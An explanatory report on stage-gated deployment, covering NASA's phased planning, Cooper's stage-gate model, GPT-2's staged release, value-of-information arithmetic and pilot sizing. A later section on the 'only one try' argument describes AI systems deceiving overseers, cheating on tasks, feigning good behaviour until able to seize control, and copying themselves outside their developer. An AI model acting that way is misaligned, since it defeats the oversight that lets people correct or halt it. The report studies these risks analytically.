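# Stage-gated deployment: deciding in steps whether an uncertain system may go further

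## What stage-gated deployment is

Stage-gated deployment is a way to bring a system into use when nobody yet knows how safe it is. The people responsible run the system on a small scale for a while, compare its behaviour with a standard they set beforehand, and then decide whether it may run on a larger scale. Drug companies work this way in phased clinical trials, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted parts of the method since 2019.

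A stage is a period in which the system runs with a fixed, limited exposure. Exposure covers how many people the system reaches, which tools and permissions it has, and how many hours it runs, so it determines how much harm the system can do during the stage. A gate is the decision between two stages. The system can advance to the next stage, stay at its present exposure while more evidence comes in, go back to the developers to be revised and retested, or be stopped.

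Suppose an online shop has a program that answers customers' complaints and can pay refunds. In the first stage, the program only drafts replies, and a clerk reads every draft before sending it. The shop writes down a pass criterion, the result the program must reach to advance. In this case, the program may propose no more than four refunds that the shop's rules forbid in 2,000 drafts. In the second stage, it answers 500 customers a week on its own and can pay each of them at most $20, so the worst possible week costs $10,000. In the third stage, it answers all 100,000 customers a week and can refund each up to $200, so the worst week would cost $20 million. This order gives the shop a chance to find a serious fault while the possible losses are still small.

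If the clerks find three forbidden refunds in the 2,000 drafts, the program advances to the next stage. If a quiet month has given them only 600 drafts, the program holds at its current stage and they keep reading. If they find thirty, nearly all for customers who claimed that a manager had promised the money, the shop revises the program and tests it again on complaints that nobody used to find or fix the fault. If the repairs keep failing, the shop stops the program. If the trouble appears only in the second stage, the shop can go back to having clerks read every draft, which engineers call a rollback. The shop can also decide wrongly, either by letting a dangerous program through (a false pass) or by holding back a safe one (a false alarm) and continuing to pay clerks for unnecessary reading.

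### Gates for money, gates for safety, and timetables

People use the terms "stage" and "gate" for three different practices, and this report is about only one of them. The terms come from the management of large engineering projects, where managers use gates to ration funding.

On 2 February 1964 the American space probe Ranger 6 crashed into the Moon without sending back any of its 3,000 planned pictures. Members of Congress told NASA they would tolerate no more failures. *On Mars*, NASA's history of its Mars missions, describes how the agency's administrator responded in part with Phased Project Planning, which took a new project from advanced studies through programme definition and prototype design to flight hardware. The purpose, according to NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968), was to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit themselves.

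Voyager, a planned Mars lander unrelated to the later probes of that name, was among the first projects on the new track. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft found a Martian atmosphere far thinner than expected. New analyses assumed a pressure of 4 to 7 millibars, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 30, and NASA had to throw out every existing proposal for a landing capsule. Headquarters put off its request for new capsule designs until it understood the consequences. In the terms above, this was a hold, and a sensible one. But the budget was the main reason the 1971 mission ended that December. NASA had hoped for $150 million to start building hardware, and Voyager got $10 million. *On Mars* calls phased planning "a double-edged management tool" because clear decision points also made it easier to redirect or end a project.

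Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, turned the idea into a general method for developing new products. Cooper (1994), in *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, counts NASA's process of the 1960s as the first generation and the "stage-gate" systems that companies adopted in the following decades as the second. The term first appeared in print in 1988, according to Cooper's account in *The Stage-Gate Model*. His version takes a product from an idea through five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers meet at a gate. The project team presents results that the managers specified in advance, and the managers judge them against criteria of readiness and business value, then decide "Go, Kill, Hold, or Recycle". If they choose "go", they also set the budget, the staff and the date of the next gate.

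Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used some form of the process, and he credits it with higher success rates and shorter development times. He holds the trademark in Canada and Europe, so the success figures deserve some skepticism. His 1994 article described the systems then in use as slow and bureaucratic.

Cooper compares the method to stud poker, where the bets rise as the players see more cards. The comparison fits money gates well, since a firm that bets wrongly loses its own money. At a safety gate, much of the risk falls on other people, such as users, bystanders or anyone harmed by misuse, and the decision depends on whether their risk in the next stage is acceptable. The same product can pass one kind of gate and fail the other. At a money gate, a firm may reject a safe product because nobody will buy it, or pass one with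 a known hazard because the expected profit outweighs the expected cost to the firm. A company can hold both reviews in one meeting, but it needs to know which one a product has passed.

At a gate, a system stays where it is until someone decides that it has passed. A gradual rollout may have no gate. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as releasing a system in steps "over a predetermined amount of time", with monitoring and research in between. Suppose the steps follow a calendar, with 1% of users on Monday, 10% on Wednesday and everyone on Friday. Engineers may well catch a fault on Tuesday, but nobody has to look at the findings before Wednesday, and the system advances unless someone intervenes.

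Sometimes a system reaches the next stage before its developer decides to move it there. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights later. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

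OpenAI brought staged release to wide attention in AI with GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a given text in coherent paragraphs, which was new enough at the time to cause alarm. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of how it released the four models over nine months.

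| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and the code of a detector |

OpenAI withheld the larger models because it feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It assumed that larger models would be more fluent and so easier to misuse, and that findings on a small model could inform the decision on the next larger one. The released model therefore got stronger at each stage, but anyone could download each version as it came out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reads the staged release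 as an attempt to buy time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to get used to such models; a delay like this has some value whatever the tests find.

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers: curious or ideological amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. On the forums it found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse of the model. Those discussing misuse showed little technical understanding.

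Outside partners studied how the models could be misused. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, two researchers at Cornell University, had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article, picked the three or four most readable results out of every twenty, and asked survey participants how credible they were. Participants rated the output of the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and that of the two largest models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In a follow-up without the hand-picking, credibility differed less between the 774-million and 1.5-billion models than between the 355-million and 774-million models, so on this measure the effect of the last increase in size looked modest.

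A simple detector distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's better detector reached about 95% on the largest. But a group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly and that its text became much harder for an existing detector to catch.

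Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring could detect little. Capable criminal groups and states do not plan on public forums, and OpenAI said that it could not devote significant resources to monitoring them. The finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" therefore applied only to amateurs. Withholding the larger models also became less useful over the months, because the smaller models and the method were public and others could rebuild the rest. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model by November.

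By the definitions above, GPT-2's release had stages and a real decision between them, but the report describes evidence that gradually gave OpenAI confidence, without a pass criterion fixed in advance. The report also describes the difficulty of weighing harms against benefits before publication and calls for better frameworks for doing so. OpenAI could not roll back a release either, because it had no way to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

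More recent staged releases tend to look different. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*, reported for Reuters that in July 2026 OpenAI was preparing to open GPT-5.6 to the public, after limiting access to a small group of vetted partners and after further testing by the US government. In this case, exposure grew through the number and kind of users. The company's later scheme, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026, starts earlier, with research and internal use before any outside release.

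### Thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

Developers now base such decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In biology, "High" means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. At "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the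 company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that crosses a threshold may still go further, but the developer has to show more before it does.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm. Developers can build safeguards into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, or add them around it by restricting who may use it, monitoring what it does, or protecting its weights against theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how OpenAI, in August 2026, grouped its safeguards into monitoring, alignment (training that makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely) and security measures that limit what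 a system can access. Since a strong model may be acceptable only with its safeguards working, the people deciding at a gate have to assess the two together, and approval with one set of safeguards does not extend to the same model without them.

A safety case is the argument that ties such evidence to a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an ordered, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to be used in one particular setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and the people who decide at the gate presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. A safety case needs an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case doesn't apply. In one illustration, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event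 with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause one, and the case no longer applies once further training or better tools push the model past a stated margin. A threshold alone doesn't provide this reasoning, because a developer whose model falls below it must still explain why such models are safe. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think through their own risks. Buhl and colleagues also report the complaint that safety cases give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly believe it does.

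OpenAI's staged release in 2019 was an easy case because little went wrong. We need to know when deciding in stages is sound before we can judge whether nine months with few problems from smaller models were a good reason to release the largest. OpenAI also never had to decide whether to give up on a failed system or repair it and try again, and how many times to try. AI developers are new to a procedure that medicine, nuclear power and aviation have used for decades, so another question is how their gates compare with those in the older fields.

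## When deciding by stages is sound

Suppose a health service is considering a program that sets patients' drug doses. Using it everywhere is worth 100 units of benefit if it is safe and −2,000 if it has a dangerous fault. Experts put the chance of such a fault at 5%. The expected value of launching everywhere at once is then 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 95 − 100 = −5, while refusing is worth 0. If these were the only choices, the service should refuse, even though the program has a 95% chance of being safe.

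Suppose the service first runs a pilot on 1% of its patients. The delay reduces the program's value by 5. If the program is dangerous, the pilot does 1% of the full harm, which is 20, and the doctors notice the danger 80% of the time. They never raise a false alarm, so a safe program is worth 95. A dangerous program always loses 5 + 20. One time in five, the doctors also miss the danger and the service launches the program everywhere, doing 2,000 of harm, which adds an average loss of 400. The expected value of the plan is 0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × (5 + 20 + 400) = +69.

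Although the pilot does not make the program itself any safer, it saves 2,000 compared with launching at once in the 4% of cases where the program is dangerous and the doctors notice in time. That is an expected gain of 80, which delay and early harm reduce by 6.

| What the health service does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 |
| Launches everywhere at once | −5 |
| Runs the pilot, then launches unless the doctors find a danger | +69 |
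| The same, but the service ignores half of the doctors' alarms | +29 |
| The same, but the first exposure already does the full harm | −10 |
| The same, but the doctors can detect nothing | −11 |

The last three rows show that the result holds only if the pilot is informative, the harm during it is small, and the service is able and willing to stop.

The pilot doesn't have to be very informative. With the other numbers fixed, the plan beats refusing if the doctors notice more than 11% of dangers. But a pilot that detects nothing is worse than no pilot. A service that knew its pilot could detect nothing would refuse to launch afterwards and lose only 6. Under the plan, the service loses 11 because it treats a month in which the doctors notice no dangers as evidence of safety, and launches.

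The harm during the pilot could rise from 20 to 1,400 before refusing became the better choice, as long as the doctors' warning still prevented the other 2,000. If the first few patients are enough to cause the whole disaster, as with a program that could corrupt every hospital's records from one terminal, the warning comes too late to prevent any of it, whatever the detection rate.

The service may fail to stop because it lacks the nerve or because it has nothing to go back to. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once pupils everywhere use them, it may be impossible to withdraw them even after everyone agrees that they harm learning. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans describes a slower version of the problem in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial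 Intelligence Adoption* (2024). By the time a harm comes to light, developers may have put so much work into one design that no usable alternative exists. He therefore wants governments to fund rival designs early.

With these stakes, the pilot is the best of the three choices whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.3% and 18%, so the experts' 5% could be quite wrong without changing the decision. Below that range, the service should launch without a pilot, since the delay would lose more than the pilot would save. Above it, the service should refuse without running the pilot.

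GPT-2's release meets these conditions rather poorly. The nine quiet months were almost no evidence about the more serious kinds of misuse, which OpenAI had little chance of detecting, and it could not recall the model once it was out. The release was justified mostly because GPT-2 could not do much harm.

### What a test is worth

The gain from the pilot is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better one can expect to do by deciding after seeing the evidence than by deciding without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned this idea into a working method for statisticians. For the health service, a free test that was never wrong would be worth 95, because the service would launch only in the 95% of cases where the program is safe, gaining 100 each time. The pilot misses one danger in five, so it would be worth 75 if it were free. Subtracting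 the 6 spent on the pilot leaves 69.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value and updates beliefs in the standard way never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding, and does strictly better if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision. After looking, they can still do whatever they would have done anyway, so looking can only add options. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson's neglected 1931 paper.

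If the people in charge would launch whatever a gate's test found, the test is worth nothing, however carefully they run it. In the example, launching breaks even when the chance of danger is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. The ratio of the stakes determines this figure, and the pass mark should be based on it too. The chance starts at 5%, just too high to launch, and a clean pilot lowers it to about 1%. The pilot is valuable because it can change the decision.

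Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free and that gathering it does not change the thing being studied. A pilot breaks the first assumption because it causes delay and some early harm, but the service can subtract these from the value of the evidence. Breaking the second assumption can be more serious. If someone steals an AI model's weights during a limited trial, the trial has changed the risk as well as measuring it.

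The proof also requires a single number for each probability, and nobody has one for a new technology. Experts might say only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't hold for people with such imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible theories of how they should decide. This matters little for the health service, because the pilot is the best choice across nearly all of that range. It would matter more if the range ran from almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe.

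### What it costs to give up a way back

Economists reached a related result by studying irreversible decisions, such as flooding a wilderness valley (Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974; Claude Henry, 1974).

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. For example, suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first decade. After that, there is a 70% chance that it is worth 100 and a 30% chance that it costs 50 because the valley turns out to hold something precious. The later outcome averages 70 − 15 = 55. A planner who expects to learn nothing compares 65 for building now with 55 for building in ten years, and builds now. But if biologists will survey the valley during the decade, a planner who waits will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 70, compared with 65 for building now.

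The first planner left out 15, the expected loss that could be avoided by waiting. Arrow and Fisher called this amount the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Building at once can still be right. If the dam earned 20 in its first decade, for example, building at once would be worth 75 and would be the better choice. Arrow and Fisher likewise wrote that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

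Later economists doubted that the effect was general. The 1974 papers covered simple benefit functions or all-or-nothing choices, and some later work suggested that the result often failed when a decision-maker could choose any amount of development and the benefits were not proportional to that amount. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that these critics mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones and that the real exceptions are rather special cases. Fisher was defending his own theorem, but their argument rests on worked counterexamples that anyone can check.

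A staged deployment should put off whatever cannot be undone. Giving 500 more customers an account on a hosted service barely reduces the ability to stop the deployment, whereas publishing the weights of the same model eliminates it.

The biologists can learn about the valley without anyone building a dam, whereas the doctors in the health service's pilot learn about the program by using it. Fisher and Hanemann call the first independent learning and the second dependent learning. When the information can only be obtained through use, the case for some use is stronger. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy.

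How much small-scale use is needed depends on how quickly the company learns less from each additional use. A few wells are enough if the company can learn nearly everything from them, but if each well only provides information about its own patch of seabed, the company learns little about the rest from small-scale drilling.

### Pilots, ramps and full launches

Two recent models of AI adoption differ on this point and so give opposite advice. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

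Each sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors that could do the least damage switch first. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half the adopting sectors would then be stuck with the technology. Under the paper's updating rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Adoption starts slowly, then speeds up, and reaches every sector after about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, or almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

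Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few lost years at the start hardly matter. The second reason depends heavily on the growth and discount rates. In the 60-year case, output grows at 3.8% a year and they discount the future at 4%, so the gains of the next century count for almost as much as today's. A higher discount rate would shorten the wait. The durations illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast of how long anyone should hold back AI.

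Acemoglu and Lensman's argument depends mostly on the assumption that people learn about the technology as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. They defend this as reasonable for misuses that people can recognise without widespread adoption, but they concede that people might also learn from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Gans assumes the opposite. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm during the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and the chance of harm is 40%. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, so society keeps it in the second period only if it is safe, which adds 0.6 on average. The total is +0.4,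 so trying the technology everywhere is better than refusing it. A trial a tenth of the size would lose only 0.02 on average, but if it found no harm, the chance of harm would still be 37.5%, and society would need it to be below 33% before continuing. Society would therefore stop whatever the small trial found, which makes the trial worse than refusing the technology outright. When adoption is reversible and the chance of detecting harm is proportional to exposure, the best choice is therefore to adopt the technology everywhere or not at all.

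Under the same assumption, 1% of the exposure would reveal 1% of the dangers, and the health service's plan would be worth −10. The pilot is worthwhile only if it reveals at least 11% of the dangers. Many faults do show up that early. A dosing error that harms one patient in a thousand will probably appear among the first 10,000 patients, even if the service treats a million. But some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but has wider effects on behaviour that emerge after deployment. He also expects the effects of AI on pupils' motivation to be hard to judge in a laboratory.

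Some caution is also warranted in Gans's model if adoption is irreversible. With the prospect of learning, an optimistic planner starts smaller than they otherwise would, and a mildly pessimistic one may start small instead of refusing. In a 2024 article for Business and Finance, Gans argued for small-scale experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. That argument fits his model only if the experiments reveal more than the model assumes, which seems likely for many harms.

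Acemoglu and Lensman's planner has no separate stages or gates, and adoption rises smoothly as confidence grows. This works because everybody in the model learns of a disaster the moment it happens and stops at once. Suppose a dosing fault takes four weeks to show in patients' blood tests. A service that starts at 1% of patients and doubles every week will have treated 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% in successive weeks, almost four times the exposure of holding at 1%, and will be about to go to 16%. Treating more patients may reveal some faults sooner, but if a fault takes four weeks to show however many patients are treated, the ramp adds harm without adding information. A ramp suits faults that show up within hours and that operators can reverse within hours. When the evidence comes late, or somebody has to read a study to find out what happened, it is better to hold exposure constant until the result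 is in.

Launching at once also looks better when reversal is quick. The figure of −5 is based on the assumption that a dangerous program, once fully launched, stays in use until it has done 2,000 of harm. If the service could always spot such a program after launch and withdraw it before the harm exceeded 150, launching at once would beat the pilot. A shop that changes the colour of a button on its website doesn't need a pilot, because it can quickly reverse a bad change. The health service can't rely on quick reversal, because withdrawing the program wouldn't undo the harm to patients who had already taken the wrong dose for a month.

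### The cost of waiting

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, states the objection that a delay postpones the benefits and, where people learn only from use, also postpones the discovery of harms. For the dosing program, the benefits may be lives saved. If each unit in the example is one life and the program is safe, five people die because of the pilot who would have lived had the program been deployed everywhere a month earlier. Nobody will know who they were, and a service that worries mainly about its reputation will be tempted to leave them out of the calculation, but it has to count them in full.

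The calculation includes deaths caused by the delay, and the pilot is still worth +69. The loss from delay could reach 74 before refusing became the better choice. Launching at once can be better than a pilot, however. If the chance of danger is one in a thousand, launching at once is worth 97.9 and the pilot plan 94.5, because more people die from the delay than the pilot's caution saves.

The same arithmetic limits how many stages are worth having. Suppose the service can follow the pilot with another just like it, which catches 80% of the dangers that got past the first. Two pilots are worth 80, compared with 69 for one. A third lowers the value to 78.4, because running it subtracts another 5 and hardly any danger remains to find. This assumes that each pilot can detect what the last one missed, but some faults escape every gate.

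So the objection is a good argument against a long series of tests that nobody expects to fail, and against holding back a system that is very probably safe. It is weaker coming from the developer, who usually bears the whole loss from a delay but only part of the harm. If the maker of the dosing program earned the full benefit but had to bear less than about 6% of the harm, it would prefer to launch at once, although launching at once is worth −5 to the public. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same pattern across the whole economy they model, where firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast. Firms sometimes also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where it can hurt the public most are not necessarily the ones where the adopting firm suffers.

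### When each step is small

Some people concerned about AI risk doubt staged release for a different reason. *Staged release*, a forum post reviewing the practice among AI companies, points out that a new model can rarely do much that models already on the market cannot. If the improvement is small, introducing it gradually gains little. The post adds that a company would not need staged release if it tested its models thoroughly, left itself a safety margin and monitored for misuse, though its author doubted that any company did all of this well.

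In the health service example, this is the case where the chance of a new danger is one in a thousand, and launching at once is the better choice. The weakness of this argument is that the risks of small steps add up. If each of fifty updates has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5%. And if danger depends on crossing some level of ability, the step that crosses it can be as small as the others. The post acknowledges this second point. It says staging is likely to matter more in a "danger zone", where smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and that models had not yet shown warning signs of being there. That judgement is now dated, because in September 2026 OpenAI placed its model Astra at its own Critical level for cybersecurity.

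In the meantime, the post recommends that a company first release a new model without letting customers fine-tune it (retrain it for their own ends) and without powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Alternatively, it recommends giving those extras only to trusted users, or to few enough others that the company can watch them closely. A reply to the post adds that staging in any form means not publishing the weights straight away. Arrow and Fisher's argument leads to the same advice, which requires little sacrifice and lets the company reverse its decision later.

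### Only one try

Deciding by stages assumes that dangers will first appear in small amounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the worst danger from AI will not appear this way. They are concerned with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human, and with alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. Their summary, reproduced in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides history into Before, when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when one is. Developers have to do all their testing Before, but the results have to hold After, in conditions nobody has been able to try.

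Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity could solve AI alignment with enough trial and error, much as the pioneers of flight learned by jumping off hills and sometimes dying. But once an AI is capable of killing everyone, the first failure would leave nobody to try again.

This is a challenge to the conditions for a sound pilot, and two rows of the table describe it. If weak systems cannot show the decisive failure, the early stages detect nothing, and the plan's value is −11. If the first sufficiently powerful system does the full harm, detecting the danger does not help, and the plan's value is −10. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. If a dangerous program caused a loss of 20,000 instead of 2,000, the pilot would have to catch 92% of dangers, rather than 11%, before the plan beat refusing. As the possible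 loss approaches everything, the pilot has to catch nearly every danger.

The case for iterative deployment extends the reasoning behind GPT-2's staged release to much stronger models. If abilities grow gradually, the first system able to do irreversible harm will resemble the one before it, which people will have studied in use. Models can deceive users or cheat on tasks long before they could overpower anyone, so developers can look for the causes while mistakes still do little harm. On this view, a company that built in secret until it had a very powerful system would have much less experience when it reached the dangerous step.

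Yudkowsky and Soares's side replies that resemblance to earlier systems may not be enough. No earlier system has been able to seize control with near certainty, and a system with hostile aims would have a reason to behave well until it could. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows for one exception. An AI with a 10% chance of succeeding might try anyway, because it expects stronger rivals later. The attempt would give people a warning, but it would not show that a system with a 95% chance, which nobody has yet observed, will behave as the weaker ones did after they were repaired.

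Critics mostly attack the certainty of the book's conclusion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) treats the book's main premises as open. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds the argument for a probability above 98% much weaker than claimed. These criticisms don't settle much about whether to proceed in stages or refuse, because even a small chance of danger can justify refusal. The health service should have refused to launch at a 5% chance of danger, though its possible loss was only twenty times its possible gain. The disagreement that matters is over how much of the decisive failure weaker systems reveal, which nobody has measured.

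The early stages are still worth having, because failures in them can count for more than successes. If today's methods cannot stop a modest system from deceiving its overseers, that is a good reason not to build a stronger one. Success would be a much weaker reason to go ahead, since the stronger system may differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a hypothetical government project, uses evidence in roughly this way. It warns that trial and error may not be possible, because losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. It therefore recommends tracking how hard deception and similar faults are to remove, and whether the remedies keep working as models grow, so that the project's leaders can halt before taking an irreversible step.

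Hastings-Woodhouse also asks the project to test much earlier than other industries do. A powerful model could do catastrophic harm while its developer is still training it or using it only in-house, for instance if someone steals its weights or it copies itself to computers outside the company. A first gate at public release would come after the exposure it was meant to control. The leaders must also keep a real option to give up the goal of building such systems quickly, which means planning for an emergency pause and for diplomacy with rival states.

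## Dividing a deployment into stages

The health service's pilot covered 1% of patients for a month, and the doctors noticed four in five dangers. A real service can't assume the same detection rate, because it depends on how many patients the pilot covers, how long the doctors watch them and what the program may do without approval.

A new stage can increase a system's exposure by adding users, permissions or running time. It can also give the system more autonomy by reducing human checks on what it does. Adding users mostly produces more of the same faults, but a new permission can cause faults that were not possible before.

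The online shop's last step raised the number of customers and the refund limit at once. If losses rose sharply in the first week, the shop couldn't tell whether larger refunds had attracted fraudsters or the wider public had brought complaints the program couldn't handle. The shop would learn more by changing one thing at a time.

| Customers a week | Limit per refund | Worst possible week |
|---|---|---|
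| 500 | $20 | $10,000 |
| 500 | $200 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| 100,000 | $200 | $20 million |

It is usually better to extend permissions before adding customers. Raising the refund limit while customers are few puts at most $100,000 a week at risk. If the shop kept the old limit and first raised the number of customers to 100,000, it would risk $2 million a week and still learn nothing about large refunds. Some faults appear only when there are many customers, such as a trick that customers pass on to one another, so the table includes a stage at 10,000 customers.

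The clerks can also reduce their checks gradually. At first they read every draft before it goes out, then every reply the same day, and later one reply in ten. Running time matters most for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. A small mistake in the first hour may affect everything an agent does afterwards, so results from a thousand ten-minute tasks are poor evidence of how it will do on a ten-hour one. A developer can cap the hours of a task, as the shop caps the refund.

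### How many sessions a pilot needs

Suppose a fault occurs at random in one session in 1,000. The chance that 500 sessions all avoid the fault is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so a pilot of 500 sessions has only a 39% chance of revealing it. A pilot of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance.

| Sessions in the pilot | Fault strikes 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
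| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The right size for a pilot depends on which faults would be unacceptable at the next stage. As a rule of thumb, the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is three divided by the fault's rate. With 100,000 customers a week, a fault in one session in 1,000 means 100 wrong refunds a week, and a fault in one in 10,000 means ten. A shop that could tolerate ten but not 100 needs a pilot of about 3,000 sessions.

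At 500 customers a week, that takes six weeks. The shop could get the same number of sessions in one week by admitting 3,000 customers, but if it checks its accounts weekly, a complete failure could cost $60,000 before the first check. The slower pilot takes five weeks longer but limits that loss to $10,000.

All these figures hold only if somebody recognises the fault whenever it happens. If the clerks overlook half the wrong refunds, a pilot of 3,000 sessions has a 78% chance of revealing the fault, and the shop needs 6,000 sessions to get back to 95%. The sessions must also be independent. If 30 customers account for all 3,000 sessions, and the fault affects only the one customer in 1,000 who has a certain old phone, the pilot has a 3% chance of including such a customer.

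Harms that also occur without the system are much harder to spot. One forbidden refund is plainly a fault, but a patient on the dosing program who has a heart attack might have had it anyway. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack during the trial period without the program and 1.1% with it, so the program causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, the service would need about 160,000 patients on the program and as many without it.

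Some faults are too rare and too severe to test for in a pilot. A pilot needs 300,000 sessions to detect a fault that strikes one session in 100,000, and it can reveal the fault only by letting it happen. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, the evidence has to come from outside real use, for example from simulations or from experts who attack the system in a laboratory.

### Harms that take time to appear

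A shop could run 3,000 sessions in an afternoon and learn nothing about a fault that takes a month to show. Suppose the dosing fault that shows in blood tests only after four weeks harms one patient in 1,000. The service enrols 3,000 patients at an even rate over a 30-day pilot and decides on the last day. By then, only the 200 or so patients who joined in the first two days have been followed for four weeks. The service has an 18% chance of having seen the fault, compared with 95% if it had followed all 3,000 for that long. To reach 95%, it has to stop enrolling and wait another four weeks before it decides.

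A pilot with more users can be shorter, but it will miss harms that take longer than the pilot to develop. If a harm affects one user in 1,000 each year, and is as likely on the first day as on any other, then observing 36,000 users for a month is as informative as observing 3,000 for a year. If the harm instead builds up over six months of use, the one-month pilot will not detect it.

The people around a system also change their behavior over time. Fraudsters need a few weeks to find out which stories work, and clerks who have read a thousand good drafts begin to skim. A pilot that ends in November also misses the Christmas returns.

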